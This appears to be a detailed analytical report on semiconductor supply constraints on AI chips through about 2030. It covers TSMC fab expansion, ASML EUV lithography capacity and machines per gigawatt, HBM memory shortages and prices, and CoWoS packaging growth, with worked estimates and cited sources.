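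TSMC doesn't publish enough to say how much all this will add, but a rough estimate is possible. Global supply of 3 to 5 nm wafers in 2025 was about 280,000 a month. Suppose that ten of TSMC's 20 plants can each process 30,000 wafers a month and the others do packaging. The ten would add 300,000 wafers a month, roughly doubling the 2025 supply. Over four years, that is growth of about 1.2 times a year, close to the 1.25 that Dean expected for AI chip volume once wafers became the limit. Samsung and Intel would add something, and TSMC may well announce more fabs, but few that it starts after 2027 will be at full output by 2030.

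If AI companies also triple their share of wafers over those four years, they would have six times as much silicon. With chips improving 1.35 times a year, computing power sold would grow about 20-fold, or 2.1 times a year. This is slower than the recent rate of 2.5 times a year but still very fast. After that, AI companies would have little room to increase their share further, and their silicon supply would grow only as fast as companies could add fabs.

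### Are there enough skilled people?

Fabs need construction workers who have built clean rooms before, and engineers who can run and improve the manufacturing process. McKinsey reports shortages of both. The United States and Europe hadn't built fabs on this scale for decades, so projects there rely on less experienced workers and take longer. Job postings for technical roles in the chip industry grew more than 75% a year in those regions between 2018 and 2022, and much of the existing workforce was nearing retirement.

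In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, a paper for a 2025 workshop on AI governance, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt examined the limits on chip manufacturing over the next decade. They concluded that it is plausible for production to expand significantly from its current level. However, they found that shortages of skilled workers make a cumulative compute capacity of more than 10³⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in AI training) unlikely by 2034.

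This limit is less restrictive than it sounds. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, or 6.3 × 10²² in a year of running at full speed. If cumulative capacity means all the arithmetic that the world's chips could do through 2034, then reaching the limit would take:

10³⁶ ÷ (6.3 × 10²²) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ H100-years

Reaching the limit of 10³⁶ FLOP would take 16 trillion H100s running for a year. At the end of 2025, the world had the equivalent of about 21 million H100s. If this stock grew 2.5-fold each year and ran constantly, it would perform about 5.5 × 10³³ FLOP in total through 2034, less than 1% of the limit. To reach the limit by then, the stock would have to grow about 4.7-fold each year. Even if chips improved by a factor of 1.35 each year, the stock would need nearly 80,000 times as much silicon at the end of 2034 as at the end of 2025.

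The finding is evidence against the most extreme scenarios, such as reaching 100,000 times today's output within a decade. It doesn't rule out a thousandfold increase, though labour could still slow growth well before 10³⁶ FLOP.

Any limit based on labour depends mostly on how fast the workforce can grow. Over nine years, a workforce growing 40% a year ends up four times as large as one growing 20% a year. Running each fab with a quarter fewer people raises possible output by only a third. The growth rate is also the hardest part to predict, because it depends on how quickly experienced engineers can train new ones and on whether AI takes over some of their work.

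### An earlier forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether AI training could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. Its central estimate was that a single developer could by then devote 100 million H100e to one training run, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. This accounts for competitors' share of the world's supply and the chips the developer would use to serve customers. The central figure of 100 million would be enough for a run of about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 45,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Epoch AI expected electricity to become a constraint before chips did, and identified packaging and memory as the main limits on chip supply at the time.

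Output since then fits the forecast quite well. If sales reach 36 million H100e in 2026, the installed stock will be about 57 million at the end of the year. If sales then grew 2.5 times a year, the stock would reach around 930 million by the start of 2030. At the slower rate of 2.1, it would reach about 630 million. Epoch AI assumed that one company could assemble 10% to 40% of the supply, which on the slower path is 63 million to 250 million H100e. Some of those chips would be needed to serve customers, but the central estimate looks achievable even if limited fab capacity slows growth.

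Later evidence gives less support to the study's ranking of the constraints. By spring 2026 companies saw chip manufacturing as the tighter limit, and CNAS quoted a Broadcom executive saying that TSMC was reaching its production limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reached much the same conclusion as Epoch AI about 2030, provided investment continues.

### Why chipmakers expand cautiously

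TSMC is spending much more on capital investment mainly because its revenue has grown. Its 2026 capital budget is about 35% of revenue, compared with around 30% over the previous three years, according to *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (techsoda, 2026). The 35% figure is based on 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, the sum of TSMC's quarterly results and its forecast for the last quarter. It might seem odd that TSMC isn't expanding even faster, since it expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, can't fill its current orders and earns a gross margin of around 66%.

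Some of this caution comes from past gluts. Chip shortages encourage companies to build, but new capacity arrives years later, sometimes after demand has fallen. The most recent bust followed the Covid-era shortage. By 2023 demand for phones and PCs had dropped, customers were working through stockpiles, and the large memory makers were losing money. During the 2021 boom, TSMC published a three-year spending plan. When an analyst asked for a similar plan in July 2026, Huang declined to give numbers and said only that spending would be much higher than in the previous three years.

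A fab is also a poor investment if it isn't busy. McKinsey says much of the industry typically needs to use more than 75% of its capacity for the economics to be favourable. The equipment lasts a long time, with some EUV machines likely to stay in use for a decade, and it has few uses outside chipmaking. TSMC loses some sales if it builds too little, but its existing fabs stay full. If it builds too much, the new fabs lose money and the spare capacity also lowers prices at the old ones.

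TSMC also has reason to discount its customers' forecasts. Several AI companies may each plan to win the same market, so their honest forecasts can add up to more than the market will buy. As Wei said in July, "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC makes its own estimate, and checks the progress of customers' data centres to make sure its chips won't sit in storage. Patel describes the same discounting at every level of the supply chain, with Nvidia building a bit less than AI companies want and Nvidia's suppliers building a bit less than Nvidia wants. If five companies in a chain each cut the request by 10%, the last would build only 59% of the original amount.

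Signals of future demand for AI chips are hard to interpret. A July 2025 commentary in Fortune (2025) described Microsoft slowing some data centre projects and reported cuts in orders for AI chips at Meta, Amazon and Google. Fifteen months later, TSMC announced its sixth record quarterly profit in a row. A foundry that had cut its plans in 2025 would have made an expensive mistake, but a later warning could prove correct. In October 2026, after calls for AI companies to slow down, the market analyst Zavier Wong said that chipmakers would quickly be affected if the biggest buyers began to pace their spending, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

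Contracts can move some of this risk to customers. Patel says that buyers can sign orders they can't cancel and even pay deposits, and that Nvidia got so much 3 nm capacity partly by committing before Google and Amazon did. But such orders cover a few years of production, and a fab has to earn money for much longer. Higher prices could also pay for the risk, but Wei has rejected sudden fourfold or fivefold increases because he thinks they would drive customers out of business.

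AI companies could speed up the addition of fabs by guaranteeing purchases for most of a fab's life or by paying for its construction. They would then bear the loss if demand fell, which would remove much of chipmakers' financial reason for caution. But a fab ordered today would still take three to five years to reach full output.

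## How many lithography machines can be built?

New leading-edge fabs also need EUV lithography machines, which only ASML makes. If ASML can't supply enough, building more clean rooms won't increase AI chip output.

ASML has been raising its output quickly. It shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it could build around 65 that year. It planned to increase that capacity by 30% in 2027 and was investigating a further 30% for 2028.

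| Year | Standard EUV machines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | Shipped |
| 2026 | about 65 | Expected |
| 2027 | about 85 | Planned |
| 2028 | about 110 | Under investigation |
| 2029 and 2030 | No published figure | First phase of a new site due in 2029 |

ASML's output for the whole of 2026 is 65 EUV machines, and it sold 17 in the third quarter. Patel's figure of about 70 a year is close. One forum post gives 65 a quarter, which is four times too high. The error may come from ASML's first-quarter results, which list 67 new lithography machines of all types, not just EUV.

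By October, ASML chief executive Christophe Fouquet had said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026). ASML may add perhaps a dozen machines to its 2028 target, according to Khaleej Times (*ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, 2026).

### What holds ASML back

Patel divides an EUV machine into four main parts. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, makes the light source. The optics come mainly from the German company Zeiss. The moving stage that carries the mask comes from Connecticut, and the one that carries the wafer comes from Europe. The two stages accelerate in opposite directions at around nine times the acceleration of gravity, and each new layer has to align with the one below to within about 3 nm.

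The mirrors are especially hard to make in quantity. Zeiss coats each one with many extremely thin layers, and a flaw in the coating or the curvature can ruin it. Patel thinks each machine has about 18 mirrors. (The count of six given earlier probably covers only those between the mask and the wafer.) Building 65 machines a year would therefore take roughly 1,200 mirrors, which is too few for mass production methods. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and training more takes a long time.

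The rest of the supply chain is also long. ASML reports 5,100 suppliers in its *2025 Annual Report*. Patel says there are over ten thousand, which may include the suppliers' own suppliers. A shortage of one specialised part can delay a whole machine.

ASML can pay for some of the expansion. By the end of 2025 it had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion to finance Zeiss's capital spending, up from €1.4 billion a year earlier, according to an essay on longform.social. The essay is a weak source for the exact amounts, but such loans make sense because ASML has no other supplier of these optics.

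For now, though, Zeiss doesn't seem to be the bottleneck. In October Fouquet said that ASML's suppliers, including Zeiss, were not limiting production. He has a reason to reassure investors, but an increase from 44 machines to about 65 in one year suggests that the suppliers can raise their output.

The tighter limits through 2028 seem to be ASML's own clean rooms and the time needed to assemble each machine. On the company's July call, published as Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Fouquet said that ASML could reach both 30% increases by using its existing space better. Much larger increases would need more room. CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that ASML began building a second campus in Eindhoven in September 2026 but won't complete the first phase until 2029.

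ASML shares some of TSMC's worries about overbuilding. It now asks for down payments that chief financial officer Roger Dassen called "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. It is holding off on taking orders for 2029 and 2030, partly so that it doesn't sell everything to the first customers who ask. Elon Musk's Terafab could become another large buyer.

In March 2026 Patel expected ASML to make about 80 machines in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, even with a very aggressive expansion. Four months later ASML was investigating whether it could make 110 in 2028. His explanation of why expansion is slow still looks right, but he seems to have underestimated how many machines ASML could make in its existing buildings.

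### From machines to gigawatts of chips

Patel used his forecast to estimate how many AI chips the world could make in 2030. He started from what it takes to fill one gigawatt of data centre capacity, including servers and cooling, with Nvidia's Rubin chips:

- 55,000 wafers at 3 nm
- 6,000 wafers at 5 nm
- 170,000 wafers of DRAM memory

He then counted EUV passes. In one pass, a machine exposes a single layer across the whole wafer. It does this in dozens of steps, each covering a field of up to 26 by 33 mm. A 3 nm wafer has about 70 lithography layers, of which about 20 need EUV, so:

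55,000 wafers × 20 passes = 1.1 million passes

The 5 nm and memory wafers add the remaining 900,000 EUV passes, bringing the total to about 2 million. Patel didn't split up the 900,000, but even at 20 passes each, the 5 nm wafers can account for only about 120,000. That leaves nearly 800,000 for memory, which is about 40% of the total, or between four and five passes per DRAM wafer.

Patel assumes that a machine processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. In a year it makes:

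75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4, which he rounds up to 3.5. So 3.5 machines working all year can print the chips for one gigawatt of data centres, and they can do it again the next year.

He thinks chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines at the start of 2026. If they add 70 that year, 80 the next, and gradually more until they are adding 100 a year, they would have about 700 by the end of 2030. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that would be enough to make 200 GW of AI chips a year if the machines made nothing else.

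Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centres costs about $50 billion, while the 3.5 EUV machines in this calculation cost about $1.2 billion. ASML's third-quarter revenue of $4.59 billion from 17 EUV machines works out at $270 million each, which would put the cost of 3.5 machines slightly below $1 billion. AI companies could pay far more per machine to get more of them, but higher prices would take years to produce more trained workers and factory space.

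### Testing the 3.5 figure

Patel's firm sells supply-chain data, and outsiders can check only part of his calculation. ASML publishes its shipments and rated machine speeds. Patel estimated the number of wafers per gigawatt, the passes per wafer, the size of the installed fleet and the speed of 75 wafers an hour. The speed greatly affects the answer.

ASML rates its current model, the NXE:3800E, at 230 wafers an hour, three times what Patel assumes. At that speed and 90% uptime, 1.1 machines could support a gigawatt of AI chips a year, and 700 machines could support over 600 GW. But the rated speed is for a set dose of light, and chipmakers often use a higher dose to print fine patterns reliably, which slows the machine. Many installed machines are also older and slower, and machines lose time to test wafers and to waiting for other steps in the line.

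Wafer production gives a rough check on how fast EUV machines actually run. Epoch AI estimated that at most 3.5 million wafers were made at 3 to 5 nm in 2025. If each needed 20 EUV passes, that would be 70 million passes, enough to occupy about 120 machines for a year at 75 passes an hour, or about 40 at 230. The other machines printed memory or other logic nodes, did development work or had only just arrived. At the higher speed, those uses and new arrivals would have to account for more than 200 machines, which seems unlikely, so the fleet's average speed in 2025 was probably much closer to 75 than to 230. This check isn't fully independent, because it relies on Patel's own fleet estimate.

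The average number of wafers each machine processes per hour should rise. Dassen said on the July call that making 30% more machines in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than in 2026, because the newer models are faster. If the whole fleet averaged 100 wafers an hour by 2030, a gigawatt would take about 2.5 machines, and 700 machines could support about 275 GW a year.

The wafer count may also be too high. My guess is that each Rubin uses 3 kW, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, so a gigawatt would power about 330,000 of them. At the 18 accelerators per wafer worked out earlier, their logic dies would need about 18,500 wafers, a third of Patel's 55,000. Nvidia is also moving its ordinary processors, switches and network chips to 3 nm, and Rubin's yield may be lower than the 60% assumed in that calculation. But to explain the whole gap, these would have to add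 about 36,500 wafers, twice the 18,500 above.

An error in the number of 3 nm wafers would change the total less than proportionally, because so much of the EUV work is for memory. Halving that number would reduce the total from 2 million passes to about 1.45 million, and the number of machines needed from 3.5 to about 2.5.

The ratio of machines to gigawatts also depends on chip design. A die that draws twice as much power halves the machines needed per gigawatt, without necessarily doing more computing, because a gigawatt measures electricity. A design with more memory needs more DRAM passes. Newer processes may also need more EUV passes per wafer, and memory makers are already replacing some older DUV steps with EUV. Faster machines lower the ratio while more demanding chips raise it, so 3.5 is probably best read as the middle of a range from about 1 to 5.

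### How many of the machines could AI get?

Patel says the 200 GW figure assumes that all EUV machines are used for AI, which they won't be, since phones, PCs, cars and ordinary servers also need EUV. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, the AI chips sold in the year to September 2025 (about 17 GW including servers and cooling) would have needed about 60 machines, roughly a fifth of the fleet. This is probably an overestimate because older AI chips need fewer EUV passes.

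If AI took a third of 700 machines, the limit would be 67 GW a year, and if it took half, 100 GW. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 GW a year. Patel finds this reasonable because it would be about a quarter of the total, and he expects OpenAI to have access to about a quarter of the Blackwell chips deployed in 2026. But 52 GW is a quarter of everything the world's EUV machines could print, whereas the Blackwell share counts only AI chips. If AI got half the machines, 52 GW would be about half of all AI chips.

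ASML's newer plans raise the limit a little. If ASML makes 110 machines in 2028 and stays at that rate, the fleet would reach 730 to 780 by the end of 2030. If it keeps raising production by 30% a year, the fleet would reach 840 to 890. But because installation takes months, machines delivered late in 2030 would print almost nothing that year.

An output of 200 GW a year would be about 12 times as much chip power as in the year to September 2025. Computing power would grow more, because chips keep improving. If energy efficiency rose 40% a year for five years, each gigawatt would deliver 5.4 times as much computing, and total computing power would be about 60 times as large. With a third of the machines, AI would get about 20 times as much. That is close to the 20-fold growth over four years estimated earlier from TSMC's plans for new fabs, so lithography and fab construction may limit AI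 chips to about the same degree around 2030.

### What a terawatt a year would take

At 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt, making a terawatt (1,000 GW) of chips a year, again including servers and cooling, would take 3,500 machines. Twenty terawatts a year would take 70,000. A thousandfold increase in the power of AI chips sold in the year to September 2025 would be 17 TW, which would take about 60,000 machines.

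The time ASML would need depends almost entirely on how fast its output grows after 2028. The table starts from a fleet of 535 machines at the end of 2028 and output of 110 machines a year. It doesn't subtract machines that wear out, and it counts every machine as making AI chips.

| Growth in annual output after 2028 | 3,500 machines | 70,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2055 | after 2600 |
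| 30% a year | 2036 | 2048 |
| 48% a year, the rate of 2026 | 2034 | 2042 |

Growth of 30% a year for two decades would be extraordinary for a machine this complicated. For 70,000 machines to exist by 2048, ASML would need to be making more than 16,000 a year by then. Using Patel's count, Zeiss would need to supply nearly 300,000 mirrors a year, up from about 1,200. That would probably require automating much of the skilled manual work.

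If every machine actually processed 260 wafers an hour, the rating of ASML's next model, 1 TW would take about 1,000 machines and 20 TW about 20,000. If ASML's output grew 30% a year, it would reach those numbers in 2031 and 2043, only about five years earlier than at 75 wafers an hour.

### Getting more from EUV

Chipmakers can raise output fastest by upgrading machines they already own. ASML sells these upgrades, and Dassen said in the company's July video interview that many are mainly software and need little downtime. The NXE:3800F, due in early 2027, is rated 13% faster than the current model.

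A brighter light source would raise output more. Patel says ASML is working to raise source power from 500 watts to 1,000. Twice as much light can halve the exposure time, but the machine still has to load, align and move each wafer. If exposure takes two thirds of the total time, doubling the light raises output by half. Across the whole fleet, that would raise the limit from 200 GW to 300 GW. But older machines may not be able to use the new source, and chipmakers are unlikely to have replaced them all by 2030.

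ASML's High-NA machines could also reduce the number of passes. NA stands for numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. A wider cone prints finer features, so one High-NA pass can replace two or more passes on a standard machine. Intel already uses High-NA for some laptop processors and plans to use it in its next process, 14A, in 2028. Samsung also plans to start in 2028, beginning with memory. TSMC, which matters most for AI chips, doesn't plan to use it until 2030 or 2031, according to Tom's Hardware. Samsung and TSMC committed to the technology in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

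High-NA machines expose a field of about 26 by 16.5 mm, half the standard size, which is too small for an AI chip with an 800 mm² die. Designers would have to join two exposures very precisely or use smaller dies and connect them in the package. High-NA machines could save some passes on the most difficult layers, but they also need Zeiss optics and ASML assembly space, so ASML will remain the bottleneck.

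### Doing without EUV

Chipmakers could replace some EUV passes with DUV multi-patterning, which uses several exposures on an older type of machine. The supply of DUV machines is larger than that of EUV machines, but it is also limited. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion DUV machines, the most advanced type, in 2026. It plans 30% more in 2027 and is considering another 30% increase in 2028.

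Replacing EUV with DUV looks like a bad option for 3 nm logic. If each of the 20 EUV layers took two to four DUV exposures, the number of DUV passes per wafer would rise from about 50 to between 90 and 130. Each extra exposure also requires more etching, cleaning and alignment, and some of the finest patterns may not be practical at all. Chinese companies use DUV in place of EUV because export controls stop them from buying EUV machines, not because it is cheaper.

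Replacing EUV with DUV looks more promising for memory. DRAM makers have been moving from DUV multi-patterning to EUV because it costs less, so they know how to make the older DUV versions. If they stopped using EUV, a gigawatt of Rubin chips would need about 2 EUV machines instead of 3.5, and 700 machines could support about 350 GW a year. Replacing EUV would take roughly 1.6 to 3.1 million DUV passes per gigawatt. ASML is planning an immersion machine rated at 330 wafers an hour, and even at half that speed, one to two and a half of them could handle the work for each gigawatt. The memory would cost more and each wafer would probably hold less of it, a serious drawback during a DRAM shortage.

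A nanoimprint machine presses a patterned mould into a soft layer on the wafer, like a stamp, so it doesn't need the light source and mirrors. Canon put one on sale in October 2023 and delivered one to a research consortium in Texas the following year. Physical contact makes defects hard to avoid, and the moulds wear out. No chipmaker is known to use nanoimprint for leading-edge logic in volume. Chipmakers seem more likely to use it first for some layers of memory chips, because these chips can have spare cells to replace faulty ones.

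Two American start-ups want to use particle accelerators for lithography. xLight is developing an accelerator-based laser to replace the tin-droplet source in EUV machines, and has aimed for a prototype in 2028. The laser might provide much more light, but chipmakers would still need the mirrors and stages that make ASML's machines slow to build. Substrate wants to replace the whole machine with one that prints with X-rays, and said in October 2025 that it hoped to start volume production in 2028. It has shown images of fine test patterns, which are much easier to make than a working chip with dozens of aligned layers.

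Past lithography machines have taken years to go from first delivery to large-scale use. ASML has been shipping EUV machines for roughly a decade, but Patel dates their use in mass production to around 2020. Intel received the first High-NA machine in late 2023, so TSMC's planned date would be about seven years later. If a chipmaker received the first accelerator-based machine in 2028 and large-scale use took another four to seven years, it would begin between 2032 and 2035.

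## Can memory and packaging keep up?

Fabs and lithography machines only produce logic dies, and a large model can't run on a logic die alone. To generate text, an AI chip has to keep reading the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, along with stored information about the text so far.

A die's connections leave at its edges, so what matters is how much data each millimetre of edge can carry. Patel compares HBM4 with DDR5, the ordinary DRAM in PCs and servers, over the same 11 to 13 mm of edge:

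- HBM4: 2,048 bits × 10 billion transfers a second ÷ 8 ≈ 2.5 terabytes a second
- DDR5: 128 bits × 8 billion transfers a second ÷ 8 ≈ 0.13 terabytes a second

With DDR5 instead of HBM, a Rubin would receive data at about a twentieth of the rate. HBM needs more fine connections than conventional packaging can provide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). So while Nvidia waits for CoWoS, it can only store its dies, because it can't put them in a cheaper package.

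### Why HBM uses so much silicon

HBM and ordinary DRAM come from the same fabs, but a wafer of HBM holds far fewer bits because the vertical wires and wide interface take up room on every die. Stacking also wastes good dies. If each of twelve dies had a 99% chance of being attached correctly, only 89% of stacks would work, and each failure could ruin all twelve dies.

HBM is usually estimated to yield a quarter to a third as many bits per wafer as standard DRAM. Forecasts in TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) imply a slightly smaller gap. The last column is calculated from the other two.

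| End of year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM bits | Bits per wafer, ordinary DRAM ÷ HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

Every extra gigabyte of HBM thus takes almost three gigabytes of DRAM from the rest of the market. Switching every DRAM wafer to HBM would multiply HBM supply by about 4.5 from the end-2026 level, but AI servers need a lot of ordinary DRAM too. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* cites a projection that data centres will use about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. If so, taking all the rest would give them only 1.4 times as much memory. Patel said in March that consumer devices still made up more than half of demand, in which case data centres' supply could slightly more than double.

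### Prices, phones and PCs

Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq (2026). TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) forecast a further 90–95% rise in the next quarter. Together, those increases would nearly triple the price in six months. Patel gives similar numbers, with prices rising from $3–4 a gigabyte before the shortage to about $12 by March 2026.

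HBM prices moved more slowly because memory makers set them once a year. HBM3e, the generation before HBM4, used to cost four to five times as much as server DDR5, but I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* forecast that it would cost only one to two times as much by the end of 2026. Since HBM yields about a third as many bits per wafer as DDR5, it has to sell for roughly three times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue. TrendForce found that a wafer of server DDR5 had been earning more than a wafer of HBM since the first quarter of 2026.

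AI companies therefore had to pay more just to stop memory makers from shifting wafers back to DDR5. Samsung has agreed a 150% price increase for its HBM4 in 2027, according to the brokerage KB Securities, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Samsung to Triple DRAM Capital Expenditure Amid Rising AI Demand*. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 63% of AI chip component costs at the end of 2025. If all HBM prices rose by 150% and nothing else changed, an AI chip's components would cost almost twice as much.

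Phone and PC buyers are paying too. Patel estimated that DRAM alone had added about $100 to the cost of making an iPhone with 12 GB of memory. Asianet Newsable reported that iPhone and MacBook prices had gone up by October 2026. In *Global RAM Shortage and Price Hikes*, Fattahi (2026) expected PC prices to rise 15–20% early that year.

The shortage hurts makers of cheap phones most because their margins are thin. Patel's analysts saw the Chinese phone makers Xiaomi and Oppo halve their volumes of low-end and mid-range models. His firm forecast that phone sales would fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027. That would be an unusually steep fall, and the forecast comes from a single firm early in the shortage.

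Even so, lower phone sales would free less memory than one might expect. If people bought 300 million fewer phones with 6 GB each, that would free 1.8 billion GB of ordinary DRAM. The same wafers could yield about 620 million GB of HBM, enough for roughly 2 million Rubins.

### Why more money hasn't produced much more memory

Samsung is on course to spend $89.4 billion on DRAM equipment and buildings in 2025–27, up from $32 billion in 2020–22, according to Bank of America estimates cited by Asianet Newsable. Yet the Korean brokerage IBK expects Samsung's DRAM wafer output to grow only 6.2% in 2026 and 1.3% in 2027, with 2027 growth of 8.3% at Micron and 11.9% at SK hynix.

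More of the money now goes to buildings, utilities and the machines that bond HBM stacks, none of which directly adds wafers. Under another forecast, Samsung would ship 58% more bits in 2027 than in 2025. With only about 8% more wafers, nearly all of that growth would have to come from denser chips.

The shortage of buildings dates from the 2023 bust, when memory makers started no new fabs. Patel says they resumed only some months after prices recovered, and he expected no significant new space for tools until late 2027 or 2028. TrendForce's July 2026 market bulletin described new fabs at all three companies as coming online, but IBK's forecasts suggest these will add little in 2027. Building a new memory fab now takes over three years, up from about 18 months, according to Asianet Newsable. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reported that one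 $13 billion SK hynix plant isn't due to run until 2030.

In the meantime, companies are looking for more space. Micron bought a Taiwanese fab that had been making older chips, and big customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's production lines and even its EUV machines.

SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, but it is also selling long contracts and benefits when customers believe this. Those contracts already cover more than half its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Samsung wants to put 60–70% of its capacity under multi-year contracts by 2030, and some customers are asking for terms that run to 2031, according to DonanımHaber's *Samsung'un bellek üretim kapasitesi 2029'a kadar doldu*.

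Estimates that suppliers can meet only 50–70% of demand probably exaggerate the shortage, because buyers who expect to receive half of what they order have a reason to order double. Some investors worry instead about a glut, and Wang (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that this worry had stalled a rally in memory stocks. A glut in 2027 looks unlikely unless AI spending falls sharply, because few extra wafers are coming. It is more plausible from 2028, when several new fabs will be increasing production at the same time. That prospect gives memory makers a reason to keep expanding cautiously, and IDC (2026) lists deliberate restraint by the major producers among the causes of the shortage.

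HBM output could grow in 2027 to about 1.7 times its 2026 level. KB Securities expects total DRAM bits to grow by no more than 20%, and TrendForce forecasts that HBM's share of them will rise from 9% to 13%. The number of accelerators would grow less if each needs more memory. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra will have 384 GB, a third more than Rubin. If every AI chip's memory grew by that much, the 2027 HBM supply would be enough for only about 1.3 times as many chips.

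### How fast CoWoS has grown

Packaging has expanded much faster. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so all the figures are outside estimates. They are given in wafers a month, counting the wafers that carry the assembled dies, not those the dies are cut from. Epoch AI took its year-end figures for 2023 to 2025 from SemiWiki and TrendForce.

The figures for later years conflict. Tom's Hardware reports industry estimates that TrendForce cited, and Asianet Newsable reports a count from Taiwan's China Times. For 2027, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives the same number as the China Times but attributes it to "market chatter". The only figure for 2028 comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC’s CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news report, so it deserves the least trust.

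| Date | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth in a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | over 106,000 | 1.5 times | Tom's Hardware |
| 2026 | over 130,000 | 1.9 times | Asianet Newsable |
| 2027 | 227,000 | 2.1 times | Tom's Hardware |
| 2027 | 200,000 | 1.5 times | Asianet Newsable |
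| 2028 | 260,000 | 1.1 to 1.3 times | AsiaAI.FYI |

The 106,000 might be an average for 2026 and the 130,000 a year-end figure, since the midpoint between 70,000 and 130,000 is 100,000, which is close to 106,000. That can't explain 2027, where the order of the two figures is reversed. But the sources broadly agree that capacity will have grown seven to nine times in the three years to the end of 2026, and will grow more slowly by 2028. Going from 130,000 to 260,000 in two years is growth of 1.4 times a year.

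TSMC also beat its own plans. In May 2024 it planned to expand CoWoS capacity by just over 60% a year, enough to more than quadruple the 2023 level by the end of 2026, AnandTech reported. That December, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) correctly forecast capacity for 2025 but put it at only 90,000 for the end of 2026.

Adding CoWoS capacity was easier than adding fabs. The wiring in a CoWoS base is much coarser than the circuits on a logic die, so packaging doesn't need EUV machines, and the lines can go into existing buildings. TSMC bought a plant in Tainan from the display maker Innolux with enough floor space for 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. TSMC also had a strong reason to expand. CoWoS brought in only 7–9% of its revenue in 2024, but a shortage would have held back sales of far more valuable logic wafers. Memory makers have less reason to expand, because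 they earn record profits while memory is scarce.

With money available, TSMC took about two years to relieve the packaging shortage that began in 2023. Demand then caught up again, and in July 2026 Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight". A month later Jun He, who runs TSMC's advanced packaging, said the company was getting very close to meeting demand, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026).

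Packaging seems to be the milder shortage, judging by prices. TSMC is considering a price increase of 10–20% for CoWoS, far below Samsung's 150% for HBM4. This is weak evidence, though, because TSMC avoids sudden price rises even when it could charge more.

The research firm DIGITIMES expects customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, or 180,000 a month, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. It also expects companies to ship 26 million high-end AI accelerators, 86% of them in TSMC packages, or about ten per CoWoS wafer. Memory may support a similar number of accelerators. If Samsung makes a third of the world's DRAM and 13% of all DRAM bits go into HBM, there would be enough HBM for roughly 25 million accelerators with 288 GB each.

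### What delays packaging now

Chen reports that packaging tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive, and equipment makers were still waiting in July for TSMC to divide up its orders. To get deliveries on time, TSMC has reportedly stopped haggling over this year's tool prices.

Testing has become slower too. Compared with a Hopper, a Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test, and a Rubin could take up to seven times as long. At seven times, TSMC and its partners would need about twice as many testers to replace Blackwells with the same number of Rubins, and about four times as many if the number of chips also doubled.

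TSMC has signed a five-year, $2 billion contract for the American foundry GlobalFoundries to make some of its interposers, the silicon bases of CoWoS packages, but production won't ramp up until the first half of 2028.

The substrate, which sits below the interposer, is a small circuit board that spreads very fine connections out to a size the server's main board can use. Suppliers build up its layers with an insulating film called ABF. He named memory and ABF substrates as the two main bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, and expects substrates to stay in short supply for several years. Buying from more suppliers helps, but their substrates bend and expand differently, which makes packaging harder to control. Substrates also contain glass cloth, which keeps them from warping when they heat up. A Japanese company, Nittobo, makes most of the best grade of this cloth. Good public figures on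 the glass cloth shortage are hard to find.

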